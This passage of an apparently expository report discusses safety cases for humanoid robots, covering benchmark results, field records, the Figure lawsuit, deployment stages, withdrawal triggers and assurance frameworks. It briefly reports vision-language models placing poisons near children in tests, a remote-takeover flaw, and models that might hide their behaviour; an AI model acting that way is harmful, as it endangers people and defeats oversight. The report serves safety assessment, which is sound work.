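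Developers can train toward a test, deliberately or not. Jindal and colleagues produced their 200 training examples using the same process that produced the benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the benchmark's format. Google also publishes the ASIMOV tests and models that it evaluates on them. An outside assessor should keep some test scenes secret and replace them regularly.

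People do not always agree on what is safe. Jindal and colleagues removed questions on which their five raters disagreed, which makes the answers more reliable but leaves out the hardest cases. When three new experts labelled a sample of Cui and colleagues' tasks, their majority differed from the official answer in 6% of the single-image tasks and 8% of the sequences. A difference of a few points between two models that score above 90% would therefore mean little. No benchmark can settle whether a robot should hand a kitchen knife to a ten-year-old who is learning to cook, so someone has to decide, and the safety case should record who made that decision and why.

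A good test score alone can't support the claim that a robot has good judgement, though a bad score can refute it. Repeating the tests can show whether an update has made the model worse, and the maker can also use the failures to find rows for the hazard log. A narrower claim is easier to support, for example that the warehouse humanoid will not put a tote in front of any of the building's fire exits. The maker can test this with the real robot at every exit and at similar places where leaving a tote is allowed.

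### Limiting the harm when judgement fails

One argument is that a robot does not need good judgement if it cannot do much damage. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Limits on speed, force and what the robot may carry still apply when the model follows a harmful instruction, if the model cannot change those limits.

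This reply is strong in the case of the warehouse. If the separate speed limit works, a robot ordered to ram a worker would only push them slowly, and the robot's map can mark the area in front of each fire exit as forbidden. The main remaining danger is that the robot falls on someone, which good judgement would not always prevent.

In a home, the reply covers much less. The models that Chang and colleagues tested did worst on poisoning, with harm in 61.1% of runs and refusals in only 6.7%. The tasks were to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or kitten. A weak, slow robot can do this as easily as a strong one. Limiting what the robot can reach would help, so the owner should keep medicines and cleaning products in a locked cupboard it cannot open. A heater that switches itself off when covered would protect against the misplaced blanket. Peanuts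 are harder to guard against because they are ordinary food, and a family with a severe allergy may have to keep them out of the house.

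## Records from robots at work

A benchmark shows how a robot responds to hazards testers set up. Records from working robots also show how often hazards arise, and may include some that nobody thought to test. So far, humanoid makers have published little more than total operating hours.

### Who has worked where, and behind what

Agility's Digit robots have the clearest record. They have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to Agility's own figures in its merger filing to the US securities regulator (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). A fleet of 20 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would reach that total in about ten months.

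According to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*, Agility also says its robots operated safely and reliably in live production during these hours. But neither Crowe nor Claims Journal reports how often a Digit fell, hurt someone or needed a person's help.

All earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers. Claims Journal quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. The fenceless Digit 5 has not shipped yet, so the 65,000 hours include no customer use of it.

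Figure AI, another American maker, has disclosed less. Its Figure 02 worked in a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, but Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that the company has published few deployment numbers. Figure reported that its newer software completed 237 of 420 household trials, about 56%, in 30 homes that it had not trained in. This success rate doesn't show how often the robot did something dangerous. Nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations.

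Koetsier puts China's share of the humanoid market at 95%, so even a complete record of Digit and Figure robots would cover only a small part of the world's humanoids.

### What 65,000 clean hours would prove

If Digit's 65,000 hours included no harmful event, the rule for clean records would put the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm at 3/65,000, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. It would still be consistent with that record for a fleet of 20 robots to harm someone nearly four times a year.

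The limit is 46 times higher than 10⁻⁶ per hour, the worst rate that performance level d allows, but the two rates measure different things. A performance level covers random hardware failures of one safety function, whether or not anyone is nearby. The field record would cover harm from the whole robot, including falls and bad decisions by software that has not failed. A robot with a perfect stop circuit can still drop a tote on someone's foot. The comparison therefore shows only that 65,000 hours is a small sample for rare events, not that Digit falls short of performance level d.

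The barriers weaken the evidence much more. If people were within the robots' reach for 1% of the time, for example during maintenance, the record contains only 650 hours of exposure. The upper limit is then 3/650 per hour, or one harmful event in about 217 hours near people. In the warehouse example, workers are within reach of each robot for about 17 minutes a shift. At that limit, a fleet of 20 could harm someone about once every 39 shifts. Even this assumes that a technician beside a robot in maintenance mode faces the same risk as a worker who meets one in an aisle.

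The hours Agility's robot has worked behind barriers are better evidence about its reliability. If Agility published the figures by model and software version, they could show how often the robot falls on a working floor, how its joints wear and how often staff have to intervene.

Larger fleets would collect hours much faster. Crowe reports that Agility projects about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030. At 4,000 hours a year each, 800 robots would take just over 11 months to collect the three million hours needed to support a limit of 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour. But if the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁶, 7,000 robots would cause about 28 harmful events a year. A maker that plans to grow this quickly needs a stricter target per robot or has to explain why that total is acceptable.

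### Injury records

Official injury records are hard to use for assessing the safety of humanoids. US employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. They would not normally have to report a bruised rib under this rule. The reports also omit the hours that robots worked, so a researcher could count severe injuries but not calculate a rate.

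Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The increase is concerning, but it doesn't show that the robots struck anyone, because people may also strain their backs keeping up with a faster pace set by a robot. The warehouse owner should therefore track all injuries in the aisles and at the stations the robots supply, and any contact with a robot.

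Public incident databases rely heavily on news coverage. They are likely to include an incident with good video, but probably miss one where a humanoid steps on a worker's foot in a private warehouse.

### The lawsuit against Figure

The most detailed public allegations about a humanoid's safety come from an employment lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

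According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that Figure 02 produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull. Futurism describes an allegation that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer in September 2025, and that Figure fired him days later.

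Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and will discredit the allegations in court. Modern Robotics reports that, as of early December 2026, no court had tested any of the claims at trial.

A verdict may not settle the engineering questions either. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) describes a wrongful termination suit, and the law firm DDG explains that the suit depends on a causal link between Gruendel's safety disclosures and his dismissal. Either side could therefore win without the court establishing how hard the robot hits or whether it is safe.

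A safety assessor doesn't have to wait for the court to rule on the alleged punch. Any maker can check for the hazard involved, in which a fault drives an arm at full force while someone is within reach. The maker can measure the arm's highest force with its software limits disabled, then show what still restrains the arm if those limits fail. A buyer of Figure's current robot, Figure 03, should ask for measurements on that model, since the force allegation concerns its predecessor.

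The dispute also matters for reporting because, whatever happened at Figure, engineers who think they could be fired for giving a warning will give fewer warnings. Adcock says that Figure keeps well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. Developers who work beside prototypes may see more close calls than any customer, but deployment totals normally leave out the hours they work.

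### What missing reports do to the figures

If each harmful event has probability r of being recorded, a clean record of T hours supports an upper limit of 3/(rT) instead of 3/T. For 65,000 hours, the limit doubles to 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour if half of all harmful events are recorded. If only one in ten is recorded, it rises to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one event in about 2,200 hours. A maker that quotes a clean record also needs evidence that someone would have noticed and reported an injury.

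Selective publication has a similar effect. Suppose ten warehouses each expect 0.7 harmful events a year. About five will have none in a given year by luck. If only those five publish, readers see no harmful events, although the ten sites together average seven a year. A site that abandons its robots after an accident may also disappear from the maker's later totals.

Comparing two sources can help estimate how many near misses neither recorded. Suppose workers report 20 near misses in a month, the robots' logs show 50, and 10 appear in both. The overlap formula that Caseley and colleagues applied to hazard logs gives an estimate of 20 × 50 / 10 = 100 near misses, and the owner has records of 60. The estimate is probably low, because workers and software tend to notice the same dramatic events.

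Without a second source, the owner could also mistake a fall in reports for an improvement in safety. If workers report half as many close passes as last month while the cameras record the same number, the aisles are no safer and workers are reporting fewer of the close passes that happen. A short form, feedback on what changed, and a rule against punishing anyone who reports would all encourage reporting.

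### Safety performance indicators

Serious injuries should be too rare to guide day-to-day decisions. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold means the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. These examples for the warehouse use invented limits and assume a fleet of 20 robots.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
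|---|---|---|
| A robot falls at most once in 1,000 hours | Falls across the fleet, including in empty aisles | Five in a week |
| The detector misses at most one worker in 1,000 encounters | Misses found by comparing robot logs with aisle cameras | Ten in a shift |
| The robot stands still within 1.27 s of a stop command | Longest stopping time | Any longer stop |
| The robot stays below 0.35 m/s near workers | Speed breaches | Any breach |

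The limit for falls shows how to choose a threshold. The fleet works about 1,540 hours a week, so the claim allows an average of 1.5 falls a week. At that rate, random variation would produce five or more falls in about 2% of weeks, so a threshold of five would cause roughly one false alarm a year. If the true rate tripled, the fleet would have about a 49% chance of reaching the threshold each week, and the owner would probably learn of the change within two or three weeks. A threshold of two would reveal the change sooner but would cause false alarms in nearly half of all normal weeks.

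Near misses are useful because they are common, but their relation to injuries can change. A robot with a new control policy might pass workers more closely but brake more reliably, so that near misses rise while contacts fall. The reverse is also possible. The owner should investigate a sample of near misses in detail rather than assume a fixed ratio of near misses to injuries.

Indicators must also measure the right thing. A robot cannot log a worker it failed to detect, so the table compares its logs with footage from separate cameras. Li and colleagues treat operational data as one layer of evidence alongside scenario tests, simulation, runtime monitoring and defined operating limits. That seems right for a new humanoid, because the indicators only become useful after people have been exposed to the robot.

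### Widening the operating domain in stages

In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026) at the US Senate, Agility co-founder Damion Shelton argued for deploying robots first in controlled settings. He also said the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". By that standard, reports of operating hours need to include counts of falls, interventions and injuries.

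Starting behind barriers helps only if the maker uses the time to study what will happen without them. The warehouse owner could proceed as follows:

- **Behind a barrier:** The person detector runs but controls nothing, while cameras check whether it finds everyone who walks past.
- **Quiet shifts without a barrier:** A few trained workers share the aisles, the robot never exceeds 0.35 m/s, and a supervisor carries a stop device.
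- **Normal shifts:** The robot may reach 1 m/s when nobody is near.

In the first stage, 3,000 passes without a miss would indicate that the detector's miss rate is below 0.1%. At 200 passes per robot per shift, 20 robots would reach 3,000 in one shift. But they might have seen only 50 different people, perhaps none of them crouching, so the owner should continue until the passes cover the postures, clothing and lighting in the operating domain. In the second stage, the fleet might have 200 encounters a night, so 3,000 would take 15 nights.

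Eide and Holt (2026) propose in *ARC-2* that a robot's permissions should shrink automatically when measurements cross a threshold, but expand only after people have reviewed the evidence. This makes sense because an unnecessary restriction means fewer deliveries, while an unjustified expansion could injure someone. Good results may also come from easier work. If near misses halve in January because half as many people are in the warehouse, the drop does not justify letting the robot into busier aisles.

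### When to withdraw a robot

The owner should write the rules for withdrawal before the first shift, so that pressure to meet a delivery deadline doesn't influence them. Eide and Holt separate triggers by urgency. A collision, a breached force limit or a sudden exit from the operating domain requires an immediate physical response. A severe decline in one ability, such as recognising people, leads to tighter limits and a new assessment. Smaller changes may require only closer monitoring.

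They also distinguish between withdrawing a robot's permission to work and stopping its motors. In their sequence, the robot first has its speed and autonomy reduced, then reaches a safe intermediate state and hands over to a person. The humanoid, for example, could put down its tote before standing still. If no qualified person responds in time, the robot makes a controlled stop.

As a last resort, after the most serious breaches, the proposal permits an immediate power cut whatever the robot is doing. This is a poor fit for a walking robot, because a humanoid that has just bumped into a worker could collapse onto them. The warehouse rules should instead specify a balanced stand or a controlled retreat, and allow a power cut only when continued movement would be more dangerous than a fall.

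Some triggers should apply to the whole fleet, because every robot of a model shares the same software. Shelton of Agility, which competes with Chinese makers, told the Senate that security researchers had found a remote-takeover flaw in a Chinese humanoid sold in the United States for less than $20,000. If a flaw in any maker's robot lets an attacker override the speed limit or the stop, the owner should withdraw every affected robot, even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

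A withdrawn robot also needs a way to return to service, or operators will have a reason to hide problems. Eide and Holt suggest a period in which a person confirms each consequential action, then a supervised trial and an audit of the cause and the repair. If the robot's permission was revoked, it must also pass full certification again. Any confirmed failure that led to a new certification becomes a mandatory test. For example, if a robot in the warehouse walked too close to someone crouching beside a pallet, every later version would have to pass a test of that situation.

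### Updates and dynamic safety cases

A software update can invalidate evidence gathered on the previous version. If the maker retrains the policy every month, a fleet of 20 robots accumulates about 6,700 hours on each version. That supports an upper limit of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ harmful events per hour if none occur. Even 800 robots would reach only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With monthly retraining, field hours alone cannot support a limit of 10⁻⁶ for fleets of these sizes, however many years they work.

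A dynamic safety case helps engineers work out which older evidence still counts, because it links the argument to current data and to the versions that each piece of evidence depends on. When something changes, engineers follow the links and mark the evidence they need to renew. For the warehouse, the links might look like this:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that probably still holds |
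|---|---|---|
| Retrained VLA | Behavioural trials, misuse tests, monitor thresholds | PFHD of the stop circuit; proof of the speed limiter |
| New weights in the person detector | Miss rates for every posture; outside assessment | Stopping times; force measurements |
| New balance policy | Stopping times, fall rates, stop-monitor tests | PFHD of conventional circuits |
| Rubber matting in an aisle | Stopping times, fall rates and stop-monitor tests on that floor | Tests of the detector's response to people |

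Engineers can easily misjudge how a change to one part of the robot affects the others. A new balance policy may change how much the robot's head sways, which changes the images the detector receives. A retrained VLA may hold the tote further forward, so that an abrupt stop tips the robot over. After every update, engineers should rerun a small set of tests across the whole robot, including tests of parts that supposedly did not change.

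*ARC-2* approaches the problem differently. It extends *ARC*, an earlier proposal for authorising robots, and measures how far a robot has drifted from the conditions under which assessors certified it. If B is the certified region and S(t) is the robot's state at time t, the drift is

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B).

The distance d is zero inside the region and grows as the robot moves away from it. Eide and Holt admit that nobody can calculate d as a single number. Engineers would instead watch several indirect measurements in four groups: the model, its cognitive abilities, its performance at work, and the environment.

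This can detect a problem that a list of software versions would miss, such as a gradual change in how workers use an aisle. But it doesn't show which test report a new policy has invalidated, so it could supplement the links in a dynamic safety case but not replace them. For models that change often, Eide and Holt propose measuring drift against limits on changes that assessors approved in advance, similar to a scheme the US Food and Drug Administration uses. A maker might get approval to retrain the VLA on more totes of the same type, provided the new version passes a fixed set of trials.

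Deciding how much weight to give a single bad measurement is also difficult. If a robot's worst score permanently limited its permissions, a faulty sensor could permanently bar it from work. With a 1% chance of a false low score each week, the robot would have a 41% chance of receiving at least one within a year and a 93% chance within five years. Eide and Holt therefore don't apply a low score until a second observation or a check of its origin confirms it. This works for noisy estimates of ability, but if there is credible evidence that a robot failed to detect a worker even once, the owner should restrict the robot first and investigate afterwards.

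They also seem too lenient about changes in the environment. They argue that gradual drift calls for recertification or a revised operating domain instead of tighter limits, because the robot has not deteriorated. But workers face the same danger whether the robot or the aisle has changed. If new lighting in an aisle falls outside the tested range, the owner should keep the robot out of that aisle, or at least slow it down, until new tests are complete.

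Nobody has shown that *ARC-2* works. Eide and Holt report no trials, simulations, false-alarm rates or validated thresholds, and they invite operators to supply the missing data. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws a robot's permission is itself a safety function that needs a performance level.

For now, the maker can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. Two robots working for a week provide about 154 hours of operation, enough to reveal a fault that makes a robot fall every day but not one that injures someone once a year. The maker should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall. The safety evidence for that version remains valid if the hardware and the aisles have not changed, but an urgent repair to the new version would need new tests before the robots went back to work.

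## Combining the evidence in one argument

Engineers can trace what a software update invalidates only if somebody has written down how the evidence fits together. For a robot, this means combining failure rates, proofs, trial counts and field records, which measure different things under different conditions. Three frameworks provide a structure for doing this.

### SACE, BIG and UL 4600

McDermid and colleagues describe eight phases of SACE. Engineers first define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which explains how the system stays safe in ordinary conditions, in difficult ones and after a fault. They then set safety requirements, check the design against them, analyse failures, plan for the system leaving its operating domain, and test the result. The documents from each phase fill in a GSN argument template. Leaving the domain is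 unusually hard to plan for with a humanoid, because a robot on a wet floor, for example, has to keep balancing until someone comes.

The BIG argument places SACE between an ethics argument above it and two arguments about AI models below it. The ethics argument covers who benefits from the system, who bears its risks, and how safety trades off against values such as privacy. Of the two model arguments, AMLAS covers models trained for one purpose, such as a person detector, and a separate module covers general-purpose models. A VLA fine-tuned to handle totes may need both because it started as a general model, and Habli and colleagues provide an optional link between the two modules for such cases. The general-purpose module is the least mature. It draws on work about language models that might help someone build a weapon or might hide their behaviour, and Habli and colleagues say such arguments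 still lack independent scrutiny.

UL 4600 works more like a list of topics. Many of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) described reviewing a case against a checklist, often one based on a standard such as UL 4600. They usually checked only that the case addressed each topic. This catches omissions, but the arguments in a case can be poor even if it covers every topic.

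None of these frameworks specifies how safe a system must be. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that SACE is not precise about the level of evidence it needs. Adler and Kläs make a similar point about AMLAS in an article for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards. They describe a proposal with two independent lines of argument: one to show that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is practicable, given the cost, and another to show with numbers that the remaining risk is low enough.

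A safety case needs to show both that the maker has done everything practicable to reduce risk and that the robot meets its numerical target. If the technology is immature, a robot can still be dangerous after its maker has done everything practicable, and a robot that meets its target may still lack a cheap measure that would make it safer. For the warehouse, SACE seems the most useful structure for the argument, with UL 4600 used late in the process to check for missing topics.

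### The nearest worked example is a simulated car

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents part of a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives a simulated car from camera images and can take instructions in ordinary language. It is the closest published precedent for a safety case for a robot that acts on what people tell it.

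The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. It applies only in a narrow context, where the car drives in the CARLA simulator, uses a camera as its sensor, and encounters other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The team examined five functions, such as interpreting camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, in nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they added "safe events", the expected outcomes when the car follows a harmless instruction.

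From this they derived two reusable patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones, with a separate claim for each driving situation. Engineers attach evidence from the system's documentation and outputs to the lowest-level claims.

The pairing of the two patterns is the part most worth copying, because a robot that refuses everything would pass the first and fail the second. Yu and colleagues justify having a car accept safe instructions partly by citing the simulator's penalty points. The reason is stronger for a humanoid, because a trapped worker may need it to obey "let go" or "back away". A humanoid maker could replace the driving situations with the steps of the job, such as lifting, carrying, turning and putting down.

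The claim that a system "is able to reject dangerous instructions" is too weak, since a robot that rejects only one in ten would satisfy it. The maker should claim a rejection rate instead. The procedure tells engineers to find suitable evidence for each of the lowest-level claims, but it should also include a step for seeking evidence against them. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions for future work, and those would be the hardest for a household robot to handle.

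### One argument for engineers and regulators

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that makers use the same assurance argument to develop a safety component and to get it officially approved ("homologated") in the EU. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act requires a safety case, but a well-kept one already contains most of the documentation they do require. The Machinery Regulation requires a technical file with the risk assessment, the protective measures, the test results, and the capabilities and limits of any data-driven safety control. The AI Act also requires material on training data, performance metrics, risk management and monitoring after sale.

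The proposal sets four conditions. Engineers should use an established development process with familiar tools, make claims precise enough to measure, choose models and assumptions that an assessor can understand, and connect every claim to its evidence. For a person detector, a precise claim might be that it never misses the same person in five successive frames. The maker can monitor for such misses after delivery and reopen the argument if one occurs.

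Locherer and colleagues describe the AI Act as it stood before the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so makers will have to check the details against the delegated acts. Most of the overlap should remain, because those acts must reflect the same requirements. So far the proposal only compares requirements on paper, and its supporters still need to show that an approval body would accept such an argument. They concede that small companies may struggle with the cost.

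No complete safety case for a humanoid appears to be public. The closest is a briefing paper, *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026), which includes humanoids among its examples of how to apply the BIG argument. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list the shortage of public examples among the obstacles to finding out whether safety cases work. Makers have some reason to keep their safety cases private, since an honest one includes weaknesses that attackers and competitors could use, but makers could still publish the claims, failure counts and unresolved doubts.

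### The warehouse argument

This sketch joins the evidence for the tote-carrying humanoid. Its targets are illustrative.

- **Top claim:** In the marked aisles, the humanoid seriously injures a worker at most once per million robot hours, and the maker and owner have taken every practicable measure to reduce the risk further.
- **Operating domain:** Closed totes of up to 10 kg, a dry and level floor, lighting above a stated level, and trained workers who may stand, walk, kneel or crouch. The robot walks at up to 1 m/s in an empty aisle and 0.35 m/s when anyone is in it.
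- **Strategy:** Argue over each main hazard, then over leaving the domain and over hazards missing from the log.

For the 20-robot fleet, the target allows one serious injury in 12.5 years. The table gives the core of the argument, with the weakest step in bold.

| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | The robot falls near a worker at most once in 29,000 hours, and few such falls injure anyone seriously | Fall counts from behind a barrier; forced stops at every phase of the stride | **Nobody has measured what a falling humanoid does to a person** |
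| Collision while upright | The robot never exceeds 0.35 m/s when someone is in its aisle | PFHD of scanners at the aisle ends; proof of the speed limiter; contact force tests | A worker with their back to a rack, for whom 0.35 m/s is too fast |
| Failed stop | The robot stands still within 1.27 s of a stop command | PFHD of the sensors and controller; timing tests | The balance software has no established failure rate |
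| Tote | The robot refuses overloaded totes and rarely drops one | Weighing tests; carrying trials | A slip that the trials did not reproduce |
| Bad order | The robot acts only on permitted orders and never blocks a fire exit | Interface tests; trials at every exit | A tote that is leaking or wrongly labelled |
| Attack | An intruder cannot disable the stop or raise the speed limit | Tests by outside security specialists | An unknown flaw that every robot shares |
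| Leaving the domain | The robot notices, puts down the tote and stands aside | Trials with wet patches, failed lamps and visitors | A wet floor that the robot does not notice |
| Missing hazard | The log contains every credible hazard | Logs from two separate teams; near-miss reports | Hazards that both teams overlooked |

The collision branch relies on the scanners at the aisle ends, so the person detector can provide extra protection without the case depending on it.

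The fall branch is the hardest to complete. Suppose falls are allowed half of the target rate, which is one serious injury in two million hours. If the robot falls near someone once every 29,000 hours, no more than about one in 70 of those falls may cause a serious injury. To show this with 95% confidence, the maker would need about 210 test falls near crash-test dummies, placed where workers usually are, with no reading that indicates serious injury. These tests would be expensive but possible, and the number in this branch is a guess until somebody runs them.

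Legs also make the second half of the top claim hard to defend, because a wheeled base would remove most of the fall hazard. The possibility of needing to climb stairs later is a weak reason for legs if the operating domain excludes stairs.

At present, the maker can only write a conditional argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. That case supports a decision about funding more work, and its claim is that a full case would be possible once engineers have added the specified controls and collected the evidence. A similar document would suit the humanoid, provided nobody mistakes it for permission to remove the barriers.

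### The same argument in a home

If the owner of the household robot takes over this argument and changes only the setting, most of the branches fail.

| Branch | What happens in a home |
|---|---|
| Fall | Fails: a toddler or frail person may be underneath, and there may be stairs |
| Collision while upright | Fails: there are no aisle ends for scanners, and the contact limits come from adults |
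| Failed stop | Partly holds: the circuit calculations carry over, but stopping times need new tests on rugs |
| Tote | Fails: the robot also handles knives, hot pans and medicine |
| Bad order | Fails: people can ask for anything |
| Attack | Needs new evidence for the home network and for visitors with access to the robot |
| Leaving the domain | Fails: children and visitors are part of ordinary life, and often no trained person can take over |
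| Missing hazard | Fails: nobody can list every chore and object |

What survives is mostly evidence about hardware. More warehouse hours would not repair the other branches, because they fail for lack of relevant evidence.

The owner can recover part of the argument by restricting the robot's tasks and environment. For example, a robot on a stable base might only fold laundry at a table in a home without children, so it handles only soft items and never climbs stairs. Its safety case could look much like the warehouse one, but the robot would do far less than the general-purpose helper in the advertisements.

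The ethics part of BIG matters much more for a robot in a home than for one in a warehouse. Habli and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone with a long-term condition to dress. It has to monitor a person who is partly undressed, it controls the curtains and heating, and a remote support team can check on it. Better monitoring may prevent an injury but also intrude on the person's privacy. The safety case should record how the designers settled this conflict and whether the person affected accepted the decision.

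### Defeaters and shared blind spots

Some reviewers test an argument by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument, such as one based on a log in which the robot took 1.5 seconds to stop. An undercutting defeater adds a fact that weakens the reasoning, for example that the robot carried no tote in the stopping tests.

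For the collision branch, a reviewer might write down these:

- A worker can reach the aisle through a gap in the racks, without passing a scanner.
- The force tests used the robot's chest, but the edge of the tote hits people first.
- Supervisors can switch off the slow mode, and will do so before a holiday.

The maker can answer the first with a barrier and the second with new tests. The third concerns how people actually work, which often differs from the written procedures. Habli and colleagues describe intensive-care nurses who are supposed to wait for a written prescription but sometimes have to give a drug before the doctor can write it. Warehouse workers will depart from the rules too, so somebody should watch a few shifts before assuming that they follow them.

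*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends making the search for defeaters as systematic as hazard analysis and recording the answers in the case. It also suggests a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. For the warehouse robot, a second team would argue that it will seriously injure someone, and the maker would have to show where that argument fails. Twelve of the 19 practitioners in the interview study had used defeaters. There is little published material to learn from, however. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, but its search found only six safety arguments, some of them from the researchers' own drone projects.

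*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered one example in which their method gave a plausible answer. A list of open defeaters is less tidy than a single score such as "87% confident", but the owner can use it to see what to fix.

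Multiple lines of evidence increase confidence if they are independent. Suppose a robot has a dangerous flaw, and physical trials and simulation each have a 20% chance of missing it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the flaw 4% of the time. But if both use only standing dummies, and this causes half of each method's misses, both miss it 11% of the time. Adding a third test with standing dummies lowers the figure only to 10%. Instead adding a test that is equally likely to miss the flaw but doesn't share this limitation, perhaps one using footage of real workers, would lower it to about 2%.

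*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces depend on one another, share causes of failure or come from different conditions. For the humanoid, a reviewer can start by asking which pieces of evidence share a camera, simulator, set of training images or team.

### When pieces of evidence disagree

A proof and a test can conflict without either being wrong. Suppose engineers prove that, if detection is perfect, the safety layer never lets the robot walk within 1 m of a standing or crouching worker. Tests then show that the detector misses 0.05% of standing workers and 2% of crouching ones. If 5% of the workers the robot meets are crouching, the detector misses about 0.15% of all workers, or one person every three and a half shifts. About two-thirds of the workers it misses are crouching.

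The proof is still correct, but it no longer supports the original claim. Citing the proof and the test as separate successes in different branches of the argument would hide the problem. The maker should instead claim that the robot keeps its distance from every worker it detects, and add a second claim about the workers it misses. The second claim needs its own evidence, such as a speed limit that works without the detector.

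Branches can also contradict each other, even when each looks fine to the team that wrote it. For example, the fall branch assumes one fall every 1,000 hours, but if the maker adds the illustrative monitor with two false alarms an hour, the resulting stops alone cause a fall every 500 hours.

Walking slowly has a similar side effect. A robot that passes a standing worker at 0.35 m/s instead of 1 m/s is within reach for about 14 seconds instead of 5. If it still falls once in 1,000 hours, a fall near someone now happens every 10,000 hours, and only about one such fall in 200 can be allowed to cause a serious injury. The number of dummy tests required rises from 210 to nearly 600. Slower walking may reduce falls enough to compensate, but someone has to measure that.

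Engineers should rarely average conflicting results. If a robot is claimed to stop within 1.27 seconds, one stop that takes 1.5 seconds refutes the claim, however many others were faster. A failure in simulation still matters when physical trials show no failures, because the trials may never have included that situation. Engineers should recreate it in a physical trial.

### Do safety cases do any good?

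In his inquiry into the Nimrod crash, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he found that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was virtually worthless as a safety tool. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* adds that he blamed a "culture of paper safety" in which documents replaced real precautions.

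Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats writing one as an example of motivated reasoning. The bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's view that regulators start to think like the people presenting the case when they should act as adversaries.

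Peter Ladkin asked in reply why civil aviation's assessors do not suffer from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, observes that some companies submit the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and sees no systematic difference in how assessors treat it. This is only personal experience, but it suggests that bias is a problem for any approval based on the maker's evidence, and that returning to fixed rules would not cure it.

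In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) answer the charge of paper safety by saying that a safety case should guide the work from the start. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Similarly, a humanoid team that drafts the part of its safety case about falls before choosing legs can still choose wheels, but if it waits until a month before delivery, it will look for reasons why the legs are acceptable.

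The objection that nobody has shown that safety cases help is harder to answer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence poor and warn of a crisis of legitimacy. They reply that most safety activities are equally untested, and that we should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. In one suggestive example, Habli and colleagues describe a sepsis treatment model that recommended a sudden large change in a drug dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Engineers traced this hazard to the model's training and reduced the figure to 8%. But this shows the value of linking hazards to training, which engineers could do without a safety case.

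The alternative to a safety case is unusually weak for humanoids because there is no standard for balancing robots yet. A safety case is therefore still worth making despite the thin evidence, though the thin evidence is a good reason not to trust one that only its author has read.

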